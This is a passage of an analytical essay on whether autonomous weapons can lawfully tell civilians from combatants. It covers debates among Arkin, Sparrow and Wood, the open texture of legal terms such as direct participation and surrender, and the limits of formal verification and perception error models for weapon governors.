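In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin concedes that target discrimination is one of several "profound technological challenges" and that success will come "not soon and not easily". His main reply to his critics is that they compare robots with an ideal soldier, when a robot only has to follow the law of war better than people do. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and a wish for revenge, and under stress they bend new information to fit what they already believe. A robot need not share these failings, and a commander can send it closer to a suspicious figure even if it may be shot first.

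Arkin (2015) calls the conduct of human soldiers an "unfortunate low bar". He doesn't expect any machine to be perfectly ethical, and he supports a moratorium until researchers establish whether the humanitarian benefit is real. He would use autonomous weapons alongside soldiers, in narrow missions and in wars between states, but not in counterinsurgency, where they would encounter more civilians.

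Arkin's examples of narrow missions are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. The zone suits a machine fairly well because almost nobody has a reason to be there, but a room in a city may have a family hiding in it. A machine with narrow orders can still face a situation that is very hard to perceive correctly, so Sparrow's way of sorting missions seems better than Arkin's on this point.

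The comparison with soldiers also mixes wrongful killings caused by fear or anger with those caused by mistaken identity. Much of Arkin's evidence, including a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq, concerns atrocities and attitudes. Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill 30 civilians, 20 out of fear or anger and 10 because they mistook them for fighters. A robot would prevent the first 20 deaths, but if it mistook civilians for fighters three times as often as the soldiers did, it would also kill 30. So the argument from human weakness can't replace evidence about how well robots tell civilians from fighters, which Sharkey said was missing.

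In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller draws on decades of psychological research to argue that people perceive and reason badly in combat. He expects that machines will eventually comply with the law better than people do. He treats spotting a uniform as object recognition, which it mostly is, and cites a claim that machines now recognize objects as well as people do. His example is a system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies that sorts photographs of consumer products, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy.

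That figure is weak evidence that machines can tell combatants from civilians. A product photograph usually shows one clean item in good light, whereas soldiers get muddy, borrow each other's jackets and wear camouflage. The score also doesn't separate harmless errors, such as a shop confusing two kinds of jacket, from lethal ones.

Sparrow rejects Arkin's standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. We expect soldiers never to attack civilians deliberately or negligently, even though many fall short, because they can comply. A commander who sends a machine that will foreseeably attack civilians can't expect this of it. Sparrow concludes that only someone who cares only about the number of civilian casualties could defend sending it.

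This is a good reply to the idea that average human conduct sets the bar, but it works less well against a commander who can only send soldiers or a robot. He can expect from the same statistics that some soldiers will wrongfully kill civilians too, and someone can take rights seriously and still think it matters a great deal that fewer people die. Commanders usually have other options, though, such as waiting, calling off the attack or using the robot only where civilians are rare. The fair comparison is with the safest realistic alternative, which is a stricter standard than Arkin's but doesn't require perfection.

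A variant of Arkin's argument appeals to civilians' own preferences. Brian Williams, whom Sparrow discusses, argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. Sparrow answers that a choice between two threats is not meaningful consent. He is right that such a preference gives nobody permission to attack, but it is some evidence about which threat is worse.

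### Weapons that mislabel and commanders who know it

The philosopher Nathan Wood defends autonomous weapons without claiming that they identify targets accurately. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he argues that the duty of distinction falls on the people who attack, since a rifle or a bomb can't tell a civilian from a soldier either. Using a weapon that mistakes bulldozers for tanks may therefore be unlawful near a building site but lawful in a desert.

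Wood tests this on a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, usually work inside, and the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a bomb that will kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone. The drone recognises combat dress with high reliability and weapons with medium reliability. It sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. He argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that the law requires the attacker to choose the drone because it does less harm.

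Critics may object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone picks her out and shoots her. Wood replies that a drone is not an agent and can't attack anyone. It executes a process, and only the commander attacks, with the command centre as his target. This doesn't fully answer the objection. If a commander told his soldiers to shoot everyone holding a long object, few people would call the cleaner's death incidental, even though he meant to hit the command centre. The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilians. An army that knows its drone confuses mops with rifles could collect pictures of mops and train the drone to tell them apart.

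Wood may be right about the law, but he accepts that machines will mislabel people, and he relies on commanders to know roughly how often. His example assumes an estimate of three to five deaths. A real commander would have to get that estimate from tests in similar buildings, and it would be wrong on a day when 15 plumbers were carrying pipes through the corridors. Wood also accepts that in irregular wars a machine will probably find it practically impossible to tell fighters from civilians when nobody is fighting, although he adds that people can't do it either. In his account, protection comes mainly from the commander's decision about where to send the weapon, which is made before any governor checks a rule.

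### What better machine vision has changed

Some of the early pessimism now looks mistaken. In 2012 Sharkey thought that limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might arrive "within the next fifty years", and that sensors could detect that something was a human but little more. Four years later Sparrow was already describing reliable recognition of military vehicles and aircraft. Ordinary vision software can now label clothing and the objects in a person's hands, and Wood considers machines capable of matching combat dress to an enemy uniform.

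A fighter in ordinary clothes may look exactly like his civilian neighbour, and better vision won't help a machine tell them apart. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) still argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants and can't understand subtle clues to people's intentions. The Harpy's problem also remains for any weapon that senses only its target.

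In February 2026, a public dispute arose over whether the newest general-purpose models have the awareness that Sharkey and Suchman found missing. The Pentagon wanted the AI company Anthropic to allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and stated that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for them. It added that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and that it had offered to help improve their reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that without proper oversight the systems could not exercise the "critical judgment" of trained troops, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

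*Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) reports a more specific reason from a source close to the company. The source said that the models behave unpredictably in novel scenarios, which in a weapon could lead to "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation". This is close to Suchman's worry that nobody can specify the conditions of a battle in advance. Before the company refused, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He was describing the Pentagon's intentions and did not address whether the models were reliable enough for such weapons.

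Anthropic's statement deserves some weight, because the company knows its own models and was risking a $200 million contract. But the statement includes no error rates, and it is about general-purpose models, not the specialised seekers that guide weapons like the Harpy. It is evidence against letting a frontier model select targets today, but it has little bearing on torpedoes that detect submarines by sound.

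Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon instead signed a deal with OpenAI that permits "any lawful use", and that a Pentagon memo in January had apparently dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. By September, the Pentagon's technology chief had confirmed that 90% of its classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The OpenAI deal leaves the military to decide which uses are lawful. On Wood's account, the military must know how often the model mislabels people in the place where it will be used before it can decide that for a weapon that selects its own targets.

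## Legal terms and classifier labels: surrender, incapacity and direct participation

To measure how often a model mislabels people, testers need the correct label for each person. Deciding whether someone is "carrying a rifle" is fairly easy, but deciding whether they are a "civilian", "taking a direct part in hostilities" or "hors de combat" is much harder, because those labels depend on law as well as appearance, and competent lawyers sometimes disagree about them.

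### Why a longer definition doesn't settle every case

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described the open texture of empirical concepts in 1945. However carefully we define "cat", we could find something the definition doesn't provide for, such as a creature that looks like a cat and then grows gigantic. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) quotes his conclusion that open texture "prevents us from verifying conclusively most of our empirical statements", and credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with introducing the idea to law in 1961.

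Hart's example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a toy car is doubtful. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains that, in Hart's view, an official should apply the rule's words in a clear case but has to use discretion in a doubtful one, considering the rule's purpose and setting. The decision becomes a precedent. Once a court has ruled on bicycles, the next bicycle case is easy, so the doubtful area shrinks, although new cases keep arriving.

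In *Closing In on Open Texture*, Thornton warns against stretching Hart's idea of open texture to cover Waismann's concerns about verification. Weapons designers mostly face Hart's problem of how to apply legal terms to borderline cases. They can ignore Waismann's imagined cat that grows to a gigantic size, but villagers who carry ammunition to fighters turn up in many civil wars.

In *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, the computer scientist John Licato (2021) imagines a guard robot that enforces Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. The robot throws a child's toy car out of the park, so the residents change the rule to "motorized vehicles". When it then classes a motorized wheelchair as a violation, they add an exception for mobility and install a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of examples labelled by law students. The robot can now recognise a model of motorcycle it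 has never seen, but it blocks an ambulance and bans a quiet electric motorcycle, even though the residents only wanted to stop noise. It also bans mini-mopeds with a confidence value of 50.01% while ignoring others in the same group at 49.99%. The residents finally set a limit of 75 decibels with "reasonable exceptions", but the robot must then decide whether to admit a charity group on scooters that make 75.1 decibels.

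Each repair in the story adds a word, such as "necessary" or "reasonable", that has doubtful cases of its own. A microphone is enough to check the decibel limit, but only because the residents have moved the hard questions into the exceptions. Without the exceptions, the rule would be exact, but it would keep out an ambulance with its siren on.

Licato, who had earlier written with Ryan Quandt about autonomous agents that follow open-textured rules, wants machines to weigh arguments for and against a reading of a rule, as lawyers do. The arguments might appeal to ordinary meaning, precedent or the rule's purpose, and the machine would act on the reading whose supporting arguments are hardest to defeat. This could work for a park robot, which can ask the scooter riders to wait. An armed drone may have only seconds, and its camera provides no evidence of the rule's purpose. Licato also suggests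 using such programs to find loopholes while people are still drafting a rule. That seems more useful for weapons, because military lawyers can spend weeks on a doubtful case before a mission and rewrite the order.

### Three legal terms and their visible proxies

*Metis AI* (2026) points out that AI systems need operational definitions and that contested concepts are hard to define this way. People who build a training set therefore choose a proxy, a visible feature that annotators can mark consistently and that usually accompanies the legal status. An annotator can mark "armed person" from a photograph, but can't tell from it whether the person is a "member of an organised armed group".

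The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the meaning of "civilian" to common sense, and the Protocol says only what a civilian is not. Sharkey argues that neither gives a computer program the step-by-step specification it needs. But the negative definition can't be the whole problem, because a program can find odd numbers by removing the even ones. It could find civilians the same way if a camera could show who belongs to an armed force or group.

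A civilian also loses protection from attack for as long as he takes a direct part in hostilities, and the treaties don't define direct participation. The ICRC published guidance in 2009 that sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
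- **Direct causation.** The harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

The Red Cross's 2009 Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities remains disputed among lawyers. It counts a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front as a direct participant, but not one who drives it from a factory to a port. It requires the harm to follow in a single causal step, so planting a roadside bomb generally qualifies but building one generally does not. Critics such as the military lawyer Michael Schmitt think building the bomb should qualify too. They also object that civilians who fight at night regain their protection from attack each morning.

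Video of a man burying something beside a road is good evidence of harm and causation but much weaker evidence of purpose. On the ICRC's account, a civilian who shoots at soldiers to stop them from murdering his family is defending himself, and his act lacks the belligerent nexus, even though a drone would record a man firing at troops. Aerial video of a man calling in mortar fire by mobile phone would show only a man on the phone, yet Wood writes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that such a call, like acting as a lookout, can amount to direct participation.

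Sparrow illustrates "hors de combat" by comparing a soldier lying in ambush with one who is unconscious, gravely wounded and out of contact with his unit. Both may be lying still in a ditch beside a rifle, and both show up on an infrared camera. An attacker who should recognise the wounded man's condition must spare him, even though he has had no chance to surrender, but may shoot the ambusher. Watching for an hour might help distinguish them, but an ambusher can also lie still that long.

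Visible wounds are also an unreliable sign of incapacity. As Wood points out, a badly wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. A classifier trained on a dataset that uses "visibly wounded" as its proxy would wrongly label that soldier as protected, and would miss a soldier knocked unconscious by a blast with no visible injury.

| Legal status | Possible proxy | Case where the proxy misleads |
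|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Unarmed person | A fighter who has left his rifle indoors |
| Direct participant | Armed person | A farmer guarding his animals |
| Surrendering | Hands raised | A soldier lifting a crate |
| Incapacitated | Person lying still | A soldier in ambush |

### A farmer with a rifle

A proxy can sound precise. Sparrow (2015) suggested in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, an article on surrender to autonomous weapons, that even identifying enemy troops might be manageable. A weapon could treat a human-sized heat signature as an enemy soldier whenever it is within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. He offered this as an example of what might be technically possible, and he warns in other work that many people who carry weapons are not combatants.

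A farmer takes a hunting rifle when he goes out to his goats, because wolves killed two of them last week. A drone detects a warm body with a firearm 20 centimetres away and returns the label "armed person" with a confidence of 0.97. The label is correct, but if the system sets the predicate "combatant" to true for every "armed person", the governor receives a false predicate.

An armed goatherd's legal status could change without any change in the image. If he is also watching the road so that he can warn fighters about a patrol, he may be taking a direct part in hostilities. If he belongs to an armed group and has a continuing role in its fighting, he is a lawful target under the ICRC's guidance, even while he tends his goats. A sharper camera would show the rifle more clearly but would not settle his status. Several weeks of observation or an informant in the village might settle it, but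 intelligence staff do that work, and the governor has to receive their findings as a separate input.

A better accuracy score can even make matters worse. Suppose a valley has 1,000 armed people, 300 of them fighters and 700 of them farmers. A classifier that finds 90% of the armed people will flag 270 fighters and 630 farmers. If its makers improve it to 100%, it will flag all 300 fighters and all 700 farmers. Its score for "armed person" will be perfect, but 70 more farmers will be in danger. In the earlier example of the town, a better classifier flagged fewer civilians because the wrong flags were the classifier's own errors. Here the farmers really are armed, so a better classifier flags more of them.

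To measure the gap, testers would need a second set of labels recording each person's legal status, based on better evidence than the photograph. They could then report how often "armed person" coincided with "lawful target" in that valley. The figure would not apply to a trench line, where the rate might be close to 100%.

Lawyers would still disagree about some of the labels. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is about rules for AI agents in general, proposes a way to measure such disagreement. It imagines a group of reasonable interpreters, whose readings must rely on the text, have legal or practical support and be free of contradictions. Each judges whether an agent's conduct complied with the rules, and the disagreement is the Shannon entropy of their judgments. With two possible verdicts, this is

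*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of interpreters who give one of the verdicts. The result is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly.

If three of five lawyers conclude that the lookout is taking a direct part in hostilities, *H* is about 0.97. An ordinary dataset would store the majority's answer as the truth, and a classifier that returned it would be scored as fully correct even though the experts were almost evenly divided. Recording the entropy would let testers set such cases aside and check whether the weapon holds fire. Entropy wouldn't reveal mistakes that all the lawyers make. Five lawyers who have only the drone's image might all take the farmer for a fighter, and *H* would be 0.

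### Recognising a clear surrender

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that surrender, at least, requires no guesswork about a person's status. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood stresses that the Protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so it is up to the soldier to make that intention clear. He can lay down his weapon and raise his hands, show a white flag or call out. Recognised gestures of surrender also involve giving up the ability to fight, so a machine can look for actions instead of inferring mental states. Wood reports that some platforms already recognise such patterns.

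Sparrow argued that recognising surrender means recognising that a soldier intends to stop fighting, to let the enemy know it, and to make this so plain that missing it would be unreasonable. Wood has the better argument about the law, because someone who drops his rifle, raises his hands and does nothing hostile has met the legal criteria for surrender, whatever he intends.

The practical difficulties Sparrow describes are harder to dismiss. Detecting a soldier is easier than detecting what he is doing. Dropping a weapon, leaving cover and raising both hands takes several seconds, and a classifier that looks at single frames could mistake the raised hands for lifting a crate. A soldier with a broken arm can't raise both hands. The signs also vary between countries and types of unit. Wood writes that aircraft can signal surrender by waggling their wings, but Sparrow writes that air combat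 has no widely agreed way to surrender. Annotators are unlikely to label a sign consistently when specialists disagree about whether it exists.

Whether a surrender is clear also depends on the observer. A white shirt waved at night may be obvious to a soldier with a torch but barely visible to a thermal camera, which doesn't record colour. The person waving it probably doesn't know which kind of camera is overhead, let alone which gestures its makers included in the training data. An army could reduce this problem by publishing the signs its drones recognise and testing those signs from realistic heights.

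A low threshold for "surrendering" would spare more people but be easy to exploit. Sparrow expects that troops would raise their hands whenever a drone came near and pick up their rifles once it had gone. The law forbids feigned surrender, but the drone may have no way to record or report it. A drone also can't take prisoners, so Sparrow thinks that troops who sincerely surrender to one, with no enemy unit nearby to detain them, would be entitled to resume fighting after a reasonable time. If that became common, armies might suspect every surrender to a machine, an outcome he calls disastrous.

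He also considers a radio beacon that would broadcast surrender on an agreed frequency. This would avoid a hard visual classification task and could work for ships and tanks, but insurgents are unlikely to carry one. For weapons to rely on beacons alone, a beacon would have to be the only recognised way of surrendering to them, and a soldier whose beacon had broken could not surrender. Using beacons alongside other signs of surrender would still save some lives, but the weapon would have to recognise those signs too.

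There is a separate dispute about how reliable recognition must be. Sparrow sets out three possible standards: the actual record of human soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. The argument for near perfection is that machines have no obvious upper limit on how well they can recognise things. Sparrow doesn't choose between the standards, but in 2015 he thought that machines might not meet even the lowest for years. That now looks too pessimistic for easy cases, since ordinary vision software can recognise a man standing in the open with his hands up in good light, but it may still be right for harder ones, such as a man crawling out of a smoking bunker.

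### Limiting attacks to tanks or to people who are firing

Most existing autonomous weapons attack equipment, and Wood argues that for these weapons, distinction is largely a matter of recognising objects. "Tank" has doubtful cases, but far fewer than "direct participant". *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formally verified legal AI, suggests that some legal rules, such as deadline and tax calculations, may leave little to interpretation. An order to attack only within certain coordinates and before six in the evening also leaves little to interpretation. So a commander who limits a weapon to tanks in a mapped area removes much of the open texture from the choice of target.

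Sparrow explains that tank crews who want to surrender typically reverse the turret, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle, and he thinks a robot might recognise this. A submarine's crew can surface, fly a white flag and come out on deck. He regards confining autonomous weapons to settings like these, where the signs of surrender are large and slow, as the most promising policy he examines. This policy helps less with incapacity, because a tank whose crew is unconscious can look just like one whose crew is waiting to fire.

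John Canning, an early advocate of narrow targeting in US policy debates, suggested attacking only unmanned systems, forces that are firing, or the enemy's weapons instead of the people using them. Sparrow replies that weapons limited to fighting other robots would have little military value, and that a shot aimed at a tank's gun can still kill the crew. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when a drone was within range, which they may lawfully do.

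Limiting attacks to people who are firing would usually protect the farmer, but not if he shot at a wolf while a patrol was passing behind it. Wood would add a check on whether the person is aiming at friendly forces or at people the law protects, which should catch many such cases but not the man defending his family. "Firing at troops" is a much better proxy for direct participation than "armed person", because farmers carry rifles every day but rarely point them at soldiers. The limit would make the weapon less useful militarily, but Sparrow himself grants that a drone that silences enemy guns just by circling overhead would be very useful.

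### Holding fire when in doubt

For everyone else, Wood would rely on the presumption of civilian status. He describes a cautious targeting program that treats people as civilians until it has conclusive evidence of direct participation. This would protect the farmer if the program recorded the doubt about his status. But the classifier's confidence of 0.97 applies only to the rifle. The doubt is about whether being armed means he is participating, and a system that treats the two as equivalent has no variable for that doubt.

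*Closing the Loop* proposes that software can check the structure of a legal judgment, such as whether it addresses every required factor, even when the judgment is open-textured. For a weapon, designers could make the governor require separate entries for harm, causation and belligerent nexus, and block the attack if any of them was unknown. The farmer's rifle would not be enough to fill in any of the three. A poorly designed system could still fill them in wrongly, but its designers would have to state what they count as evidence of each, and lawyers could challenge it.

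The presumption of civilian status does not protect the wounded soldier in the ditch, who is a combatant whether or not he can fight. His protection depends on whether the attacker should have recognised his condition. Wood argues that this varies with the information reasonably available, so an infantryman clearing a trench has a stricter duty than the pilot of a fast aircraft. The law has to allow for such differences, since nobody can act on information they couldn't have obtained. But an army shouldn't be able to reduce its duties by fitting cheaper cameras, so lawyers should ask what sensors it could reasonably have used, as well as what the drone recorded.

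Status can also change after the last check. Sparrow gives the example of a torpedo, which may travel for up to 40 minutes, so the target ship could surrender after the launch. He regards hitting a ship that has surrendered in that time as a tragedy but not a crime, provided that whoever fired the torpedo had checked the target first. He describes such a weapon as being on a "tight leash". A robotic submarine that hunts across a wide area is on a "long leash", because no person has checked the particular ship it attacks.

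Sparrow adds that if launching a weapon counts as attacking everything it might strike, the chance of attacking someone who has surrendered rises with the number of possible targets. If each of 50 ships independently has a 1% chance of having surrendered, the chance that at least one has done so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. He is undecided about whether a low enough risk could justify long autonomous patrols. Restricting a weapon that can't recognise surrender to short flights against targets that a person has just observed would avoid most of the problem, but it would rule out the long patrols that make such weapons attractive to navies.

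## Formally verified governors and what their proofs assume

A rule such as "hold fire if anyone's status is unknown" protects people only if the software applies it every time. Arkin and colleagues ran their prototype through two missions, which left most combinations of assertions untried. Formal verification can cover every combination. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes it as assessing whether a specification written in formal logic is true of a system. Model checking is one very successful way to do this.

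### How model checking works

Suppose a governor receives ten yes-or-no assertions. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and the assertions can also change while the governor is running its checks. Testing would cover some of these cases, but a model checker explores every state the program can reach and checks every possible run against a stated property, such as "whenever 'surrendering' is true, the weapon does not fire". If a run breaks the property, the checker prints it as a counterexample, which shows the programmer the exact steps that lead to the bug. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for every run.

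AJPF, a model checker for programs that make decisions, explores the paths through the program's actual code. Many other model checkers examine a simplified model of the program, and a mistake in the model can hide a mistake in the program. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) explains that checking the actual code is feasible because the program that makes the high-level choices usually reacts to simple alerts, such as a value crossing a threshold. An aircraft's flight controls, by contrast, have a practically unlimited number of states. In a weapon, a confidence value of 0.66 would be converted to "true" before reaching the part that AJPF can check.

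### An aircraft that picks the least bad plan

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, applies AJPF to a program that controls a civilian unmanned aircraft. The program stores entries called "beliefs", which can be wrong, just like the assertions on Arkin's blackboard.

Arkin's governor vetoes forbidden actions. A veto works for a weapon, which can usually hold fire, but an aircraft that is running out of fuel has to come down somewhere. The aircraft's program therefore ranks its options. It normally follows plans that obey the Rules of the Air, and if those fail, it gets new ones from a separate planner. Each new plan comes with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate, each ranked by number, with higher numbers for graver violations. The program selects the plan whose worst violation is least grave and breaks ties by comparing the other violations.

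In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. Landing in a field with people in it risks hitting them (rank 5). Landing in a field with power lines risks damage to critical infrastructure (rank 4) and to objects on the ground (rank 3), among other things. Landing on an empty public road also risks damage to infrastructure (rank 4) but otherwise breaks only a low-flying rule (rank 2), so the program chooses the road.

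The researchers ran the model checker on a different scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on and doesn't give way. The Rules of the Air require a right turn. When that fails, the planner offers a left turn, an emergency landing or a return to base. The checker explored every order in which these plans might succeed or fail, and proved four properties of this form:

□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(*L*))

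Here □ means "always", B means "the agent believes", and *L* is a list of concerns at least as grave as φ. Whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan violates φ, it also believes that every plan it hasn't tried violates something at least as grave.

Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. Other checks have been much slower. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, mentions verification taking four days to check four properties of an unmanned aircraft. Researchers have since tried other formalisms, such as the Petri nets in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025). But *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends AJPF, for example to prove that the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location".

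### Where belief and fact come apart

In the four properties, every claim about the plans comes after the belief operator B, so it describes what the agent believes about them. If the planner describes a road as empty when there is a car on it, the aircraft can land on the car without violating any of the properties. This could not happen in the prototype, because the researchers had written the planner's answers by hand for each scenario.

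The program also infers that a situation is safe when it lacks a belief to the contrary. In a scenario about brake failure, it infers that all is well unless it believes the brakes have failed. In the head-on scenario, it treats the collision as avoided once it no longer believes that an intruder is approaching. So if the sensor loses the intruder in cloud, the program's beliefs change as they would if the intruder had turned away.

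The proofs also take the ethical ranking as given. In the brake scenario, the aircraft can veer left into runway lights, veer right towards a member of staff, or carry on towards an aircraft with people aboard. The text ranks the collision with the crewed aircraft as the gravest outcome, but the printed program listing has the four ranks in reverse order. Under the paper's rule for comparing plans, those ranks would make the aircraft carry on towards the crewed one. This is probably a slip in the listing, but a model checker could still prove that a program with those ranks follows its policy, because the error would be in the policy itself.

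Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge the limits of such proofs. They describe a rescue robot that searches a disaster area, and prove that it believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot might still fail to detect a survivor under the rubble. They don't count this as a fault in the decision-making, since the robot did its best with the information it had. If they add the assumption that the sensors detect people accurately, which the robot's program does not guarantee, they can prove that the robot either finds the survivor or the area really is empty.

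### The gap as a formula

For a weapon, let C mean that a person is a civilian, L that the system labels the person a civilian, and F that the weapon fires at the person. A verified governor guarantees

L → ¬F

but safety requires

C → ¬F

The second statement follows from the first only if C → L is also true, which means that the system labels every civilian correctly. No classifier achieves this without exception, so a probability is more useful. The chance that the weapon fires at a given civilian is

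P(F | C) = P(F and L | C) + P(F and ¬L | C)

The proof makes the first term zero. The second can't be larger than the chance that the system mislabels the civilian, so

P(F | C) ≤ P(¬L | C) = ε

The proof can't reduce ε, but the actual risk may be lower than ε because the governor might hold fire for another reason, such as the person being outside the kill zone.

Even a small error rate ε makes a mistake likely over enough encounters. If a weapon encounters *n* civilians and its errors are independent, the chance that it mislabels at least one is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 encounters, that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping the chance below 5% over the same number of encounters would require an error rate of about 1 in 20,000.

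The formula applies to separate encounters, not video frames. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 1,000 frames of one man in about 33 seconds, and successive frames show him in the same light from almost the same angle. If the classifier mistakes his umbrella for a rifle in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

Suppose the classifier mislabels one civilian in 1,000 in every frame and never mislabels the others. The error rate per frame is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of any error in a random person's clip is 0.1%, not the 63% that independent errors would produce over 1,000 frames. Designers who require ten consecutive frames to agree before the weapon can fire might raise 0.001 to the tenth power and expect an error to be practically impossible. In this example, the rule makes no difference, because the classifier still mislabels the same one civilian in 1,000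 in all ten frames.

### Putting the classifier's errors into the model

Researchers can include perception in a proof by replacing the camera and the neural network with a table of their errors. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. They ran it on 11,108 labelled images to build a confusion matrix, which records how often the network gave each answer for each true state. The network was correct 95.7% of the time when the aircraft was pointing left, but only 51.6% of the time when it was pointing right, which it reported as "straight" 37.7% of the time.

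They put these frequencies into a model of the aircraft and its controls. At each step, the model draws an estimated heading at random according to the table, the controller steers by that estimate, and the aircraft moves. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. This result is about the aircraft's actual position, which the proofs about belief did not cover. The same method could calculate the chance that a weapon fires at a civilian during a mission.

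The calculation assumes that the images are independent samples from the conditions of use and that those conditions don't change. The model also draws a new error at every step, so it treats errors in successive images of the same position as independent.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much this can matter. They split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network estimated heading with 91.25% accuracy in bright images but only 53.87% in dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance of straying too far from the centreline over 40 steps, for an aircraft that almost always starts out straight and centred:

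| Lighting | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at each step | 30.7% |

An aircraft doesn't move from daylight to darkness and back at every step, so 30.7% isn't a good estimate for either a bright run or a dark one. An army that pooled its test images this way might approve a drone for night missions because it performed well in daylight.

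Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for conditions that change in an unknown order. If the chance of error in each stretch is at most ε from any permitted starting condition, and each stretch leaves the system in a permitted condition for the next, the chance of error over *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This resembles the earlier formula but doesn't require independent errors, because ε bounds the chance of error even from the worst permitted start. It does require an expert to list the conditions in advance and supply representative images for each, which Suchman doubted anyone could do for a battle.

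The frequencies in a confusion matrix are estimates from a limited number of images. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) therefore uses confidence intervals to make its perception model pessimistic. If the models of the controls and the vehicle are also pessimistic, the verification result will be too, with high probability. The method worked as intended in simulated tests of automatic emergency braking, including one with a realistic object detector.

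### Carrying a proof to a new place

These methods describe the place the images came from. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure whether a proof still applies somewhere else. They build a model with a range for each error rate and calculate that the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β. They then collect labelled data in the new place and estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates there fall within the old ranges. This gives a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system in the new place is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β.

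This is clearly better than assuming nothing has changed, because γ rises as the new place looks less like the old one. But so far the researchers have tested it only on a synthetic navigation task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Their formal guarantee is for their most cautious method, but in practice they prefer to take the median of the confidence values across states, because states with little data make the worst value unreliable. The median can be good even when results are poor in almost half of the states, which for a weapon might include every state with a hospital nearby.

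The method also needs true labels from the new place. Engineers can get these for a taxiway by measuring the aircraft's position, but for a town they would need to know who was a civilian. An army with reliable records of that would have much less need for the classifier.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies how accurate the perception system must be for the whole system to be safe. Engineers calculate this bound from the safety requirement, then try to show that the perception system meets it. The contract guarantees safety as long as perception errors remain within the bound.

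For example, suppose a rule forbids strikes within 500 metres of a hospital, and the contract limits the error in the estimated distance to 20 metres. A governor that blocks every strike within an estimated 520 metres will obey the rule. This method works well for distances and positions but not for labels, because there is no safety margin between "civilian" and "combatant". To protect every civilian, the contract would have to require that the classifier never mislabels one, which is the missing premise C → L again.

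Watson and colleagues point out that engineers can't use a contract to determine how safe the system is when perception violates the bound. According to Peper and colleagues, researchers also haven't examined what happens to these contracts when the visual conditions differ from those the original model was based on.

### Conformal prediction

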